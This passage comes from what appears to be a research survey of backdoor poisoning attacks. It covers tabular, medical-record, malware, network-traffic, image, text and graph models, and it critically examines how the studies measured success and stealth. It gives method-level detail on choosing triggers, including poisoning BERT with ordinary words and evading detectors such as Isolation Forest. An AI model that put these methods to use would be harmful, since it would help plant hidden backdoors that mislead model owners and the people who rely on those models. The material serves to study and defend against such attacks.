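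Neither the paper nor its appendices explain the result, so this account is an inference. A list of the features and values in the mode trigger would show whether it is correct. Pleiter and colleagues checked that no clean row contained their combination of values, while Tajalli and colleagues describe the method without mentioning this check. If Tajalli and colleagues skipped the check, they tested a weaker attack than the original, and an attacker who counted the matching rows would have chosen different values.

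### Success without a backdoor

It is unclear how much of CatBack's own success rates comes from poisoning, because the method searches for a shift that makes an *unpoisoned* surrogate predict the target class. In the loan table, the shift of 0.25 turns every renter into an owner, and the clean tree would then predict "repaid" for all ten applicants. The optimisation would favour this shift for that reason, yet the attacker would not need to poison anything to use it.

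Tajalli and colleagues do not report how often the finished trigger works on an unpoisoned model. Without that figure, readers cannot calculate the attack success rate difference proposed by Shen and colleagues, or tell how much of CatBack's success comes from the backdoor and how much from the shift. The omission matters more here than for *Tabdoor*, whose mode values moved clean models' predictions towards the target class only as a side effect.

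After Tajalli and colleagues pruned and retrained the poisoned FT-Transformer, the trigger worked only 25 per cent of the time on Adult Census Income and 23 per cent on Bank Marketing, although clean accuracy remained above 80 per cent. The trigger should have kept working on the repaired models if the shift alone had been enough, so the backdoor was probably responsible for most of the success in these two cases. On the large datasets, random values succeeded almost every time even though nobody had optimised them against a model, so poisoning alone can evidently produce near-perfect results there.

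Neither argument provides a general baseline for CatBack. On Bank Marketing, its success rate against FT-Transformer with class 0 as the target rose from 87 per cent at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent to 100 per cent at 10 per cent. The additional poison presumably caused that 13-point rise, but the initial 87 per cent could come from any mixture of the two effects.

The definition of success adds to the uncertainty, because the paper's formula counts all triggered inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. In Credit Card Fraud, 99.8 per cent of the rows are in class 0, so a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 99.8 per cent with class 0 as the target. CatBack's rates of 99.8 to 100 per cent in that setting are therefore almost no evidence that the trigger works. The results with fraud as the target are better evidence, because an ordinary model almost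 never predicts fraud, but they don't show whether the poisoning or the shift produced the effect.

### No agreed measure of how noticeable a change is

When an attacker may change every column, it matters how conspicuous the changes are. For images, researchers can use scores that approximate human vision. For text, they can measure how far a replacement word departs from the original meaning, and for speech, how loud the added noise is. Tables have no equivalent measure, which Tajalli and colleagues list among the limitations of their work.

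They separate two properties that authors often treat as one. A trigger is imperceptible if neither a person nor a simple statistical check would notice anything odd about the input. It is stealthy if it escapes detection more broadly, including by defences that inspect the model's internal behaviour. A trigger can be obvious in the table and still escape a detector that looks for something else, so the later results against automated defences do not measure imperceptibility.

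Tajalli and colleagues suggest that such a measure should have two parts: feature-level similarity, which would compare each value with the original, and interaction fidelity, which would assess whether the relations between columns survive. Applicant 4 in the loan table, a 22-year-old renter with three years in the job, shows why both are necessary. Changing the three years to 20 alters only one column and gives it a common value, but a 22-year-old cannot have spent 20 years in a job. Changing the housing to "with family" and the income from 30 to 20 thousand dollars alters two columns but describes a believable applicant. A count of altered columns would therefore rank the two changes in the wrong order.

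The proposal does not include a formula. Tajalli and colleagues expect interaction fidelity to vary between datasets and to require a specialist's help, for example to say how a patient's age relates to a medical condition. Both parts also require comparing the altered row with the original. A bank that receives only the poisoned table does not have the original, so it can only judge whether the row is plausible as it stands.

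As evidence that the changes attract little attention, Tajalli and colleagues show that the frequency codes for race and relationship in the census data were nearly the same before and after poisoning. Any attack would pass this test at a low poisoning rate, because altering 2 per cent of the rows can change a category's share by at most 2 percentage points, even if every altered row combines values that no real person could have.

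## Triggers that respect dependencies between features: health records, malware and network traffic

A trigger made only of in-range values can still produce a record that could not be real, such as the 22-year-old with 20 years in a job. In some kinds of data, these contradictions are much easier to find. Data travel over a network in packets, so a connection cannot carry 5,000 bytes in zero packets. A patient's height should not rise and fall by the hour, and a program whose parts do not fit together will not run.

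### Feature vectors and the objects behind them

A model reads a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes some object. A loan application is almost the same thing as its feature vector, so an applicant who writes a different number on the form also changes the vector. For a program, software computes the numbers from the file, so an attacker needs a file that yields the chosen numbers and still works. Windows programs consist of sections, for example, and one widely used set of features counts both the writable sections and all the sections. A trigger that adds writable sections must therefore raise both counts.

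Researchers distinguish experiments in feature space, which edit the numbers directly, from experiments in problem space, which edit the real object. Feature-space experiments show what a model can learn, but an attacker may be unable to make the same changes to a real object. A valid object can also look unusual. For example, a program with 17 empty sections may run well, but very few programs have so many.

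### Health records and change over time

*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) reports an attack on models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. The data covered 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Each record has 17 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 816 values, of which about 57 per cent are missing.

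For each measurement, the trigger is a series of 48 numbers, one per hour, which the attacker adds to the patient's own values. To make the series believable, the attacker estimates the covariance matrix of the measurement's values at different hours and draws a random series with the same covariance. The series for height shifts all 48 hours by about the same amount, because height hardly changes during a stay, while the series for blood pressure can fluctuate as blood pressure does.

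Joe and colleagues measured the size of each series t by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(t) = √(tᵀ C⁻¹ t)

This distance measures a shift in standard deviations and accounts for correlation. In the earlier example of loan amounts and instalments, raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of 1.0, while moving them in opposite directions gives 6.3. The attack limited the change to each series to a distance of 2. If the data were Gaussian, a real patient's series would typically be 6.9 from the average, so the trigger was small by comparison.

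An attacker who cared only about effectiveness would instead choose a low-variance direction, such as a slight zigzag in the patient's height. A model should learn this easily, but a doctor reading the chart would see at once that something was wrong.

The trigger also keeps scores on an ordered scale, such as a coma scale, within valid categories and leaves missing values missing. The attacker changed the labels of the poisoned records, so this was a dirty-label attack. With up to 5 per cent of the training records poisoned and the trigger at full strength, the attack succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time against logistic regression and two neural networks. The models' performance on clean records hardly changed.

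The network that processed the hours in sequence was the hardest to attack. Joe and colleagues suspect that it relied mainly on the last few hours, so most of the trigger would have had little influence.

The method preserves dependencies over time but not between measurements, because it draws each of the 17 series independently. It could raise a patient's systolic blood pressure and lower the diastolic pressure, although the two normally move together. One covariance matrix for all 816 values would capture such links, but it has 333,336 distinct entries to estimate, compared with 19,992 for the 17 smaller matrices. Joe and colleagues tried the large matrix and judged by eye that its triggers were less natural, which they attribute to unreliable estimates. They did not test whether a statistical check could find the poisoned records.

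*SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in medical AI, later tested a simpler trigger on the same task. It added random shifts with an average of 0.1 to the numerical features that an attacker could change. Against a random forest and logistic regression, the attack's success again rose with the poisoning rate. A model can therefore learn a trigger built without the covariance, which suggests that the covariance matters more for hiding the attack than for making it work.

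### Patterns of missing values

Doctors order tests for a reason, so a missing value can provide information about the patient. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) note in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* that several studies recommend giving models this information. Engineers often supply it as a mask, a second table that records whether each value was measured or filled in.

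Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used the mask of missing values as the trigger. The attacker picks one pattern of 816 present and missing values and imposes it on every poisoned record. To match the pattern, the attacker deletes values that should be missing and fills in those that should be present but were never measured, either by repeating the previous reading or by entering a standard default, as hospital software often does.

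A random mask would look wrong, because some measurements are taken every hour and others once a day. The attacker therefore trains a variational autoencoder on genuine masks, using one neural network to compress each mask into a few numbers and another to reconstruct the mask from them. The attacker then feeds random numbers to the second network to produce new masks that resemble real ones.

Joe and colleagues checked how closely the generated masks resembled genuine ones by measuring the similarity between pairs of masks. They set a threshold that half of the pairs of genuine masks exceeded, and 45 per cent of the pairs with one genuine and one generated mask exceeded it.

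The new trigger also needed far less poison than the one from 2021. Against the simplest of the four models, it succeeded 98 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent, while the earlier attack needed 3 per cent. Joe and colleagues explain that the earlier trigger looked different in each record because it could change only the values present, whereas the mask is always the same.

That consistency also makes the attack easier to find. A generated mask may look normal in one record, but at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, a few hundred training records would share exactly the same 816 entries. Genuine patients rarely share such long patterns, so a search for duplicate masks would probably expose the poison. The similarity test compares masks in pairs and cannot detect this repetition.

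The attack can also target a group of patients. When Joe and colleagues poisoned only the records of patients who weighed over 80 kilograms, the trigger also worked on lighter patients. To prevent this, they added the trigger to some lighter patients' records and kept the correct labels, so the models learned to ignore it in that group. Joe and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker against models that do not take the mask as input, since these have less to learn from the trigger.

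### SHAP values and malware detectors

Outsiders can supply training files for malware detectors but not the labels. An attacker can therefore submit harmless files that contain a trigger, then put the same trigger into malicious ones later. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied clean-label attacks of this kind. Its main dataset, EMBER, has 2,351 features for each Windows program and 600,000 labelled training examples, half of them malicious.

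They chose the trigger with SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features. The shares φ add up to the model's output:

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average output and M is the number of features. Each feature's share is the change in the output when its value is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the values could be revealed. Suppose a bank's model has an average output of 0.4, on a scale where positive numbers mean that repayment is more likely than not. For one applicant, renting contributes −1.5, income −0.3, time in the job 0.2 and age 0. Adding these to the average gives −1.2, which corresponds to a 23 per cent chance of repayment.

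The sum of a feature's SHAP values over many files shows which class it generally favours, while the sum of their absolute values shows how much it matters, whichever class it favours. If a feature contributes 2 in half of the files and −2 in the other half, the first sum is zero but the second is very high.

In what Severi and colleagues call the independent strategy, the attacker takes the features with the largest absolute totals and then selects a value for each one separately. One version uses the rarest value in the data, because few genuine files will contradict the backdoor there. The other looks for a common value that has little effect on the prediction, by minimising

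1/c + Σ|S|

where c is the number of files with the value and S is the feature's SHAP value in each of them. The first term rewards common values, but it can never exceed 1, while the second grows with every file that has the value. With an average |S| of 0.01, a value in 10,000 files scores about 100 and a value in ten files scores 0.2. The formula can therefore select quite rare values, contrary to its purpose.

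### Choosing each value in light of the earlier ones

The combined strategy accounts for dependencies between features. It selects the feature that most strongly favours the harmless class, and a common value of that feature that also favours that class. It then discards every file without that value and repeats the search among the rest.

In the loan table, an attacker who wants "repaid" would first choose "owns", which leaves applicants 5, 6, 8 and 9. Three of these have 20 years in the job, and two of those three are 45. The resulting trigger, a 45-year-old owner with 20 years in the job, matches two real applicants. Choosing the most common value in each column separately could have produced the impossible 22-year-old.

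On EMBER, hundreds or thousands of genuine files matched combined triggers with up to 32 features. With the independent strategy, no genuine file matched once the trigger had more than three or four features.

Severi and colleagues attacked the tree-based model LightGBM and a neural network. They poisoned 1 per cent of the training files, or 6,000 files. The table shows the share of malicious files that each poisoned model classified as harmless, counting only files that a clean model recognised as malicious.

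| Trigger values | LightGBM, 8 features (%) | LightGBM, 16 features (%) | Neural network, 16 features (%) | Neural network, 32 features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rarest | 85 | over 99 | 66 | 88 |
| Independent, little effect | 97 | over 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Combined | 76 | over 99 | 89 | 95 |

The combined trigger was the weakest against LightGBM with eight features, but clearly the best against the neural network. Some of this success may not come from the backdoor, though, because the trigger's values already favour the harmless class. For example, a model without the backdoor would also grant the loan to an owner with 20 years in a job.

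Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) provide the missing baseline in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*. They rebuilt the combined triggers and tested them on a neural network before and after poisoning.

| Features in the trigger | Success on the clean model (%) | With 30 poisoned files (%) | With 300 poisoned files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 45 | 76 |
| 8 | 74 | 66 | 86 |
| 16 | 81 | 78 | 91 |

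The trigger alone accounted for most of the success. Poisoning added 11 to 20 percentage points with 300 files, but made the trigger less effective with 30. The independent triggers never succeeded on the clean model, so their results are a much better measure of the backdoor's effect. These figures come from a different network and far fewer poisoned files than the original study used, but they suggest that its results for the combined strategy overstate the effect of poisoning.

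### From editable numbers to working files

Most of EMBER's features are of little use to an attacker who has to produce a working program. Many are hashes, and it is hard to make a file that produces a chosen hash value. Severi and colleagues excluded these, which left 35 features. They then removed any that depend on several others, such as the total number of sections, which left 17.

With only these features and a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the independent triggers succeeded 41 to 59 per cent of the time in the reported cases. The combined trigger succeeded only 17 per cent of the time against LightGBM and 15 per cent against the neural network, but it was much harder to detect. Isolation Forest, an algorithm that looks for rows that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when they carried the independent triggers but only about 200 when they carried the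 combined one.

Even these 17 features did not suit every file. Severi and colleagues tried one trigger on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. Three quarters of the harmless programs could carry it and stay harmless, but only 47 of the malicious ones could carry it and still behave maliciously. A success rate measured in feature space counts the remaining programs as usable too.

Other kinds of file have different constraints. Android apps in the Drebin dataset have yes-or-no features, and Severi and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add features, since removing one might break the app. A combined trigger with 30 features then succeeded 57 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent. On Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDF files, a trigger of the same size succeeded 79 per cent of the time with 1.5 per cent poisoning, although the results varied widely when the attacker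 poisoned fewer files.

The attacker also did not need all the training data. Against LightGBM, when the attacker could edit every feature and knew the type of model, a trigger computed from a fifth of the training set came within about four percentage points of one computed from all of it. An attacker with a fifth of the data, 17 editable features and a different surrogate model, using the combined strategy, succeeded only about 11 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, and about 40 per cent at 4 per cent.

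### Sparse regions

Tian and colleagues argue that a trigger works best in a region of feature space with almost no genuine files, whichever class those files favour. This agrees with the theory of constant shifts, in which overlap with clean rows weakens the backdoor.

To find sparse regions, they rank features by a variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − (files in the most common group of values) / (all files)

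For numerical features, the groups are five equal segments of the feature's range. If 97 per cent of files fall into one segment, the ratio is 0.03 and the other four segments are nearly empty. The attacker picks the features with the lowest ratios. For each feature, the attacker then uses the rarest value in the segment with the fewest files, ignoring empty segments.

This differs from choosing the rarest value, which may have many close neighbours. For a count of references to the Windows registry, the rarest-value rule gave 77, near the crowded end of the range, while Tian and colleagues' rule gave 874, in a part of the range with hardly any files.

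The attacker also selects which harmless files to poison. The attacker uses a model's predictions to give each file a p-value, the share of harmless files that are at least as atypical of their class. The attacker then poisons files with a p-value below 0.01, for the same reason that the earlier clean-label attack poisoned the least typical images.

With 30 such files, or 0.01 per cent of the harmless class, a four-feature trigger succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against a neural network trained on EMBER. Independent triggers with the same files succeeded 40 to 51 per cent of the time. The Android features were less vulnerable, because a yes-or-no feature has no long empty range. With ten poisoned apps, a four-feature trigger succeeded 47 per cent of the time and a 16-feature trigger succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

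Severi and colleagues chose files at random, which may also explain why doubling the poison from 6,000 to 12,000 files reduced the success of one independent trigger against their neural network from 63 to 46 per cent. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern when they added many typical harmless files. The model can already classify these files without the trigger, so training on them does little to teach it the backdoor.

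The sparse trigger does not respect dependencies. Each value occurs in some harmless file, but the attacker selects the features one at a time without checking the combination, so the trigger is in bounds but may be far from the training distribution. The neural network's input scaling probably magnified that distance. Tian and colleagues scaled each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value like 874 becomes very large in a column where nearly every value is close to zero. LightGBM uses thresholds, so this scaling does not affect it, and the attack was much less effective when they transferred it to that model.

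Tian and colleagues also tested attackers who lacked the victim's data but knew the features and took their files from the test portion of the same dataset. With 16 editable features, 30 poisoned files on EMBER and 100 on the Android data were enough for success rates above 99.9 per cent. These attackers still knew the distribution very well, because the test portion has the same source and format as the training portion. An attacker who collected programs from elsewhere might find different regions empty.

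To test whether sparsity was the cause, Tian and colleagues removed it by replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, then merging groups of values that covered less than 8 per cent of the files. The neural network's clean accuracy on EMBER stayed at 99.2 per cent, and small amounts of poison no longer worked, even when the attacker knew about the change. Poisoning over 15 per cent of the training files still gave the attack a success rate of about 70 per cent. The improvement was modest on the Android data, where the only option was to drop rare features.

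The rule discards detail because it limits each value to a range that runs from three interquartile ranges below the lower quartile to three above the upper quartile. If more than three quarters of the files have a zero in some column, both quartiles are zero, so the rule changes every other value in that column to zero.

### Network traffic and the arithmetic of totals

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked models that distinguish malicious from ordinary network traffic. Each row of the data summarises all the connections that one computer makes on one port (a number that identifies a service) within 30 seconds, with totals, minimums and maximums for packets, bytes and duration.

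| Connections in the window | Total packets | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with 4 and 10 packets | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| The same two and one with 20 packets | 34 | 4 | 20 |

The attacker can add connections but not remove them, so totals and maximums can't fall. A trigger also can't set the total to 15 and the largest connection to 20, although each value is ordinary on its own.

The basic attack avoids such contradictions by using real traffic as the trigger. The attacker selects eight important features and a high value for each, then looks for a recorded example close to those values. Because the connections in the trigger really occurred together, their values are consistent with each other. But this traffic comes from the malicious class, so it may look out of place among ordinary connections. The attacker can instead trim the recorded traffic to what the chosen features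 require, or generate new connections with a Bayesian network.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability distribution for each variable given the ones it depends on (its parents). Multiplying these gives the joint distribution:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This requires much less data than counting every combination. Suppose that the trigger fixes the port and the protocol, the set of rules by which the computers communicate. The network then generates the other details of a connection in order:

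1. The service, from its frequency among connections on that port.
2. The state of the connection (for example, whether it ended normally), from connections with the same protocol and service.
3. The number of packets sent, from its overall distribution.
4. The number of packets received, given the number sent.
5. The number of bytes in each direction, by drawing a size for each packet and adding the sizes up.

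The last step makes the packet and byte counts agree. If a connection has three packets and the sizes drawn for them are 60, 400 and 52 bytes, the total is 512 bytes. A connection with no packets gets no bytes.

The diagram omits other dependencies. For example, the number of packets sent does not depend on the service or the state of the connection, so the method could generate a failed connection that carried a lot of data. Severi and colleagues designed the diagram from statistical associations and their own expertise, and left some links out because they were too complex to model. They acknowledge that the method might generate connections that cannot occur in practice.

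### Stealth and success in network traffic

Severi and colleagues compared the three kinds of trigger on CTU-13, a dataset of traffic from a university network that includes infected computers. The attacker had 15 per cent of one recording period and could not change any labels.

| | Borrowed traffic | Shortened traffic | Generated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against gradient boosting, at 0.5 per cent poisoning or more | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
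| Success against a neural network | about 70% | about 40% | over 70% |
| Difference from clean traffic | largest | middle | smallest |

Generating the traffic therefore did not reduce the attack's success, and the triggers contained fewer connections. Shortening the borrowed traffic did weaken the attack, at least against the neural network.

The gain in stealth is less certain. Severi and colleagues compared the training data before and after poisoning using the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the fields of the log. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no values in common. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the average distance for all three triggers stayed well below 0.24, the distance between the clean training and test data.

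This is a weak test because the poison is diluted in a large amount of clean traffic. Even if 1 per cent of all connections had values that never occur in the clean data, the distance would be only about 0.07. It would reach 0.24 only if such connections made up about 11 per cent of the log. The poisoning rate is measured in summary rows, so the share of added connections may not be exactly 1 per cent, but the distance would be small for almost any trigger of modest size. The generated traffic may also have scored best partly because it added fewer connections, not because each one looked more natural.

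Isolation Forest gave a different ranking. Severi and colleagues trained it on clean data and scored how well it identified the poisoned rows, with 1 being perfect.

| How the attacker chose the features | Borrowed traffic | Shortened traffic | Generated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on the attacker's own data | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.078 |
| SHAP values from gradient boosting | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.099 |
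| SHAP values from the neural network | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.052 |

The detector did badly in every case. Shortened traffic was always the hardest to find, and generated traffic had no clear advantage over borrowed traffic. The two tests examine different things, since the Bayesian network makes individual connections look normal, while the detector checks only the summary rows, where the trigger still needs high values for the chosen features.

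The victim's choice of features affected the attack more. In another experiment, the victim replaced the totals and maximums with a latent representation of each block of 100 connections. An attack with borrowed traffic then succeeded only 7 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, and 63 per cent of the time at a rate of 10 per cent, even though the trigger filled half of each poisoned block.

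## Naturally plausible triggers in images, text, graphs and reinforcement learning

Anyone with a table of data can count how often each entry occurs in a column such as housing. A photograph consists of thousands of pixel values, none of which is individually unusual when the picture shows a cat wearing a hat. To build an ordinary-looking trigger from images, text, graphs or reinforcement learning data, an attacker has to work with larger units, such as objects, words, members of a network or situations in a game. These units also have frequencies and typical combinations, but the attacker must first find a way to count them.

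### Hats on cats

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used hats as a trigger. They pasted computer-rendered hats onto varying numbers of cat photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They left the labels unchanged, so this was a clean-label attack. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the model's prediction towards "cat".

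The attacker has to know that hats occur in the dataset but are rare. The trigger in the bank example, a 60-year-old in a new job, also had to occur in the data but be rare. However, no frequency table exists for hats.

People photograph cats in hats, but a pasted hat may have the wrong lighting or a hard edge. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the images as at least somewhat realistic and suggest that careful editing or an image generator could make them look unedited. They use the experiment to argue that, without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature.

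### Objects that already appear together

An attacker can avoid pasting a trigger into photographs by using ones that already contain it. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched for such triggers in ImageNet and in Open Images, whose annotations list the objects in each picture. For example, if the trigger is a pair of jeans and the target class is "horse", the attacker finds pictures that show both jeans and a guitar and changes their label from "guitar" to "horse", without editing the pictures.

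The search represents the dataset as a network in which each object is a point and each link records a pair's joint frequency, the number of pictures that show both objects. A good trigger has strong links to many other objects, because the attacker needs enough pictures to poison in every class. The attacker can only relabel existing pictures and so needs a combination that occurs often, whereas the attacker on tabular data could create rows and wanted one that hardly ever occurs.

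Objects that often appear with the trigger cause problems if they also appear with one another. Suppose that jeans are the trigger and often appear in pictures with guitars, motorcycles and helmets, and that most of the motorcycle pictures also show a helmet. If the attacker relabels all of these pictures, the model may learn that helmets indicate the target class, and it will then misclassify clean pictures of helmets. The method therefore looks for the largest group of classes that often appear with the trigger but seldom with one another. In this example, it would keep guitars and motorcycles and drop helmets.

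Wenger and colleagues trained classifiers on ten-class datasets of this kind after poisoning a fifth of the training images. The table shows average results for triggers from Open Images.

| | No backdoor | Trigger, without removing overlapping classes | Trigger, with overlapping classes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 79 | 58 | 72 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 0 | 63 | 68 |

The zero in the first column means that the trigger objects did not already suggest the target class, so the poisoning produced the effect. But the attack is much weaker than one with an artificial patch. It needed a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, worked about two thirds of the time and lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points, which an owner with a clean model for comparison might well notice.

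The set-up also favoured the attacker because the clean part of each dataset contained only pictures without the trigger, so the model never saw a correctly labelled guitar next to a pair of jeans. An attacker who controlled only some of the data would have to overcome the effect of such pictures. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and faces because people might include them in a picture by chance and accidentally activate the backdoor, but jeans and chairs are common in everyday photographs too.

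The pictures are genuine, so inspecting the images alone could not reveal the poisoning. A person could more easily spot the wrong labels, such as a guitar labelled as a horse. Automatic checks were less effective. One that looks for unusual latent representations flagged 65 per cent of the poisoned pictures, but removing those and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4 per cent on average.

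### Triggers that work on unpoisoned models

Some objects act as triggers even though nobody has tampered with the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else. They also cite earlier work in which antlers made models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". The models learned these associations from genuine pictures, whereas the hat became associated with cats because someone had added hats to the training pictures of cats.

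An attacker who uses the tennis ball needs to know which objects are already associated with which class, but needs no access to the training process. It is debatable whether the resulting classification is an error, since the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. A misclassification caused by adding antlers to a horse is more clearly an error, because the animal is still a horse.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors. They say a clean model has one if a fixed transformation makes it misclassify most inputs, even though a person would still recognise the original class. "Natural" refers to the backdoor's origin rather than the trigger's appearance, so the trigger may be a patch of coloured noise that no camera would produce.

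They downloaded 56 clean models: 40 that classified images, 14 that processed text and two that analysed computer programs. For each model, they took types of trigger known from poisoning attacks and used optimisation to look for versions that worked without poisoning. The search usually needed 100 pictures for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. On one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture produced the target label for 94 per cent of the 50,000 test pictures.

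The success rates depended on the form of the trigger. Each rate is an average over 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the most successful trigger of that form for each model.

| Form of trigger | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another class | 100 |
| Small patch | 88 |
| Faint pattern over the whole picture | 86 |
| Colour filter | 68 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 32 |

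The highest figure is the least convincing because the trigger may not meet the definition. If half of a picture shows an aeroplane and the other half a car, a person might not give the original answer either. At the low end, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 10 per cent, because Tao and colleagues counted the whole test set, a tenth of which already belonged to the target class.

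Text models had similar weaknesses. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean model's classification in 90 per cent of the test cases. The word is ordinary but would look odd in most reviews.

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors come mainly from the dataset. To test this, they built triggers that worked on three image models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on the new models, and the weakest changed around half of the predictions on three of those models. All eight models had learned from the same dataset, so a shared quirk of the data is a likely explanation. Models trained on other pictures of the same classes would be a sharper test, because if a trigger worked equally well on them, its success could not depend on one particular dataset.

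If the explanation is right, an attacker who knows the training data could attack a model without poisoning it. The attacker could train several surrogates on the same data, find a trigger that works on all of them and use it against a victim's model they have never seen. Searching for poisoned examples would not help the victim, because there would be none. Retraining the model on pictures that carry such triggers helped more. In one test, it reduced the success rate of patches from 95 to 27 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 93 to 91 per cent, but the half-picture triggers still worked every time.

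### Words that lean towards one label

Text is the closest of these cases to tabular data because words are easier to count than objects. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) uses word counts to design a clean-label attack on text classifiers. Its trigger is a set of everyday words such as "just", "really" and "film". The attack makes each word slightly more typical of the target class, and the model adds up the evidence when several of them occur in the same sentence.

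The attack chooses words by a z-score, which measures how far a word's labels depart from those of the dataset as a whole. Let p₀ be the share of all sentences that have the target label, p the share among sentences with the word, and f the number of sentences with the word:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / f)

Suppose half the film reviews in a set are positive and the attacker can add any one of three words to 30 positive sentences.

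| Word | Sentences with the word | Positive ones among them | z before | z after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and neutral | 20 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Already leans positive | 100 | 60 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Very common and neutral | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.7 |

The second word is the best choice because it already correlates with the target label in the genuine reviews. Thirty additions hardly change the third word's correlation with that label, because the word appears in too many negative reviews.

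To keep the sentences natural, the attacker uses a language model to find words that could fit at each position, as replacements or insertions. The attack rejects words the model gives a probability below 3 per cent and changes that move the sentence too far from its original meaning. It also limits the number of changes to 35 per cent of the sentence's length. Within these limits, it picks the word that can reach the highest z-score, puts it wherever it fits in the sentences the attacker controls, then repeats the process with the next word. When the backdoored model is in use, the attacker rewrites a sentence in the same way. In the paper's example, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film".

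Gupta and colleagues attacked BERT by poisoning 1 per cent of the training sentences, about 69 of the 6,920 film reviews. They compared two versions of BITE, one in which the attacker could count words in the whole training set and one in which the attacker saw only the sentences they would contribute, all from the target class. The table also includes two earlier attacks, one that rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible and one that rewrites them with a rare grammatical structure.

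| Dataset | Bible style (%) | Rare structure (%) | BITE, own sentences only (%) | BITE, whole training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 17 | 31 | 32 | 63 |
| Hate speech | 55 | 78 | 63 | 79 |
| Emotions in tweets | 21 | 33 | 31 | 48 |

Access to the whole training set raised BITE's success rate by 16 to 31 percentage points. In the example above, an attacker who sees only positive sentences cannot tell the three words apart, because they differ in how often they occur in negative sentences. Without the full training set, the attacker chose words only by how many of the contributed sentences could contain them, which tends to favour very common words.

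When its knowledge of the training data was restricted, BITE did worse than the rare sentence structure on two of the three datasets. Similarly, CatBack did worse than random values on a small table when it had only a tenth of the data.

The baseline problem probably inflates all four hate-speech figures, because the target class is "clean" and an ordinary model would label some hateful posts clean anyway. On the film reviews, BITE scored 0.78 out of 1 for preserving the original label, so some of the rewritten negative reviews may have become more positive.

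Human readers found BITE's sentences slightly more suspicious than those in Bible style but less suspicious than those with the rare structure. A victim can compute the same z-scores as the attacker, and Gupta and colleagues tested a defence that deletes every word with a score above 3 for any label. With 5 per cent of the film reviews poisoned, it lowered BITE's success rate only from 66 to 57 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. Many words in unpoisoned reviews also favour one label, so a high score is weak evidence of poisoning.

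### False neighbours in a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with links between them. In a network of bank transfers, for instance, each account could be a node with features such as its age and turnover. A graph neural network classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can influence the prediction for an account without altering the account itself. The attacker only needs to open a few new accounts, which serve as the trigger, and link them to the existing one.

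*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) examines two earlier attacks, GTA and UGBA, in which a neural network generates a different trigger for each target node. GTA doesn't restrict the features of the trigger's nodes, and its generator produces extreme values because the victim's model learns those most easily. UGBA requires the trigger's nodes to resemble the target node, but measures resemblance only by the angle between their feature lists. That angle is zero between an account with 2 transfers and 3 customers and one with 200 transfers and 300 customers, so the trigger's values can still be far too large.

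The attack that Zhang and colleagues designed, DPGBA, trains the generator against a detector. The detector estimates the probability D that a node is genuine, and the two networks pull the following sum in opposite directions:

Σ (genuine nodes) log D(v) + Σ (triggers) log(1 − D(g))

The detector is trained to maximise the sum and the generator to minimise it. If the detector gives a trigger a 10 per cent chance of being genuine, the trigger contributes −0.1 to the sum. If the generator improves the trigger until the detector gives it a 90 per cent chance, the contribution falls to −2.3. The detector is then trained on the new triggers, and the process repeats.

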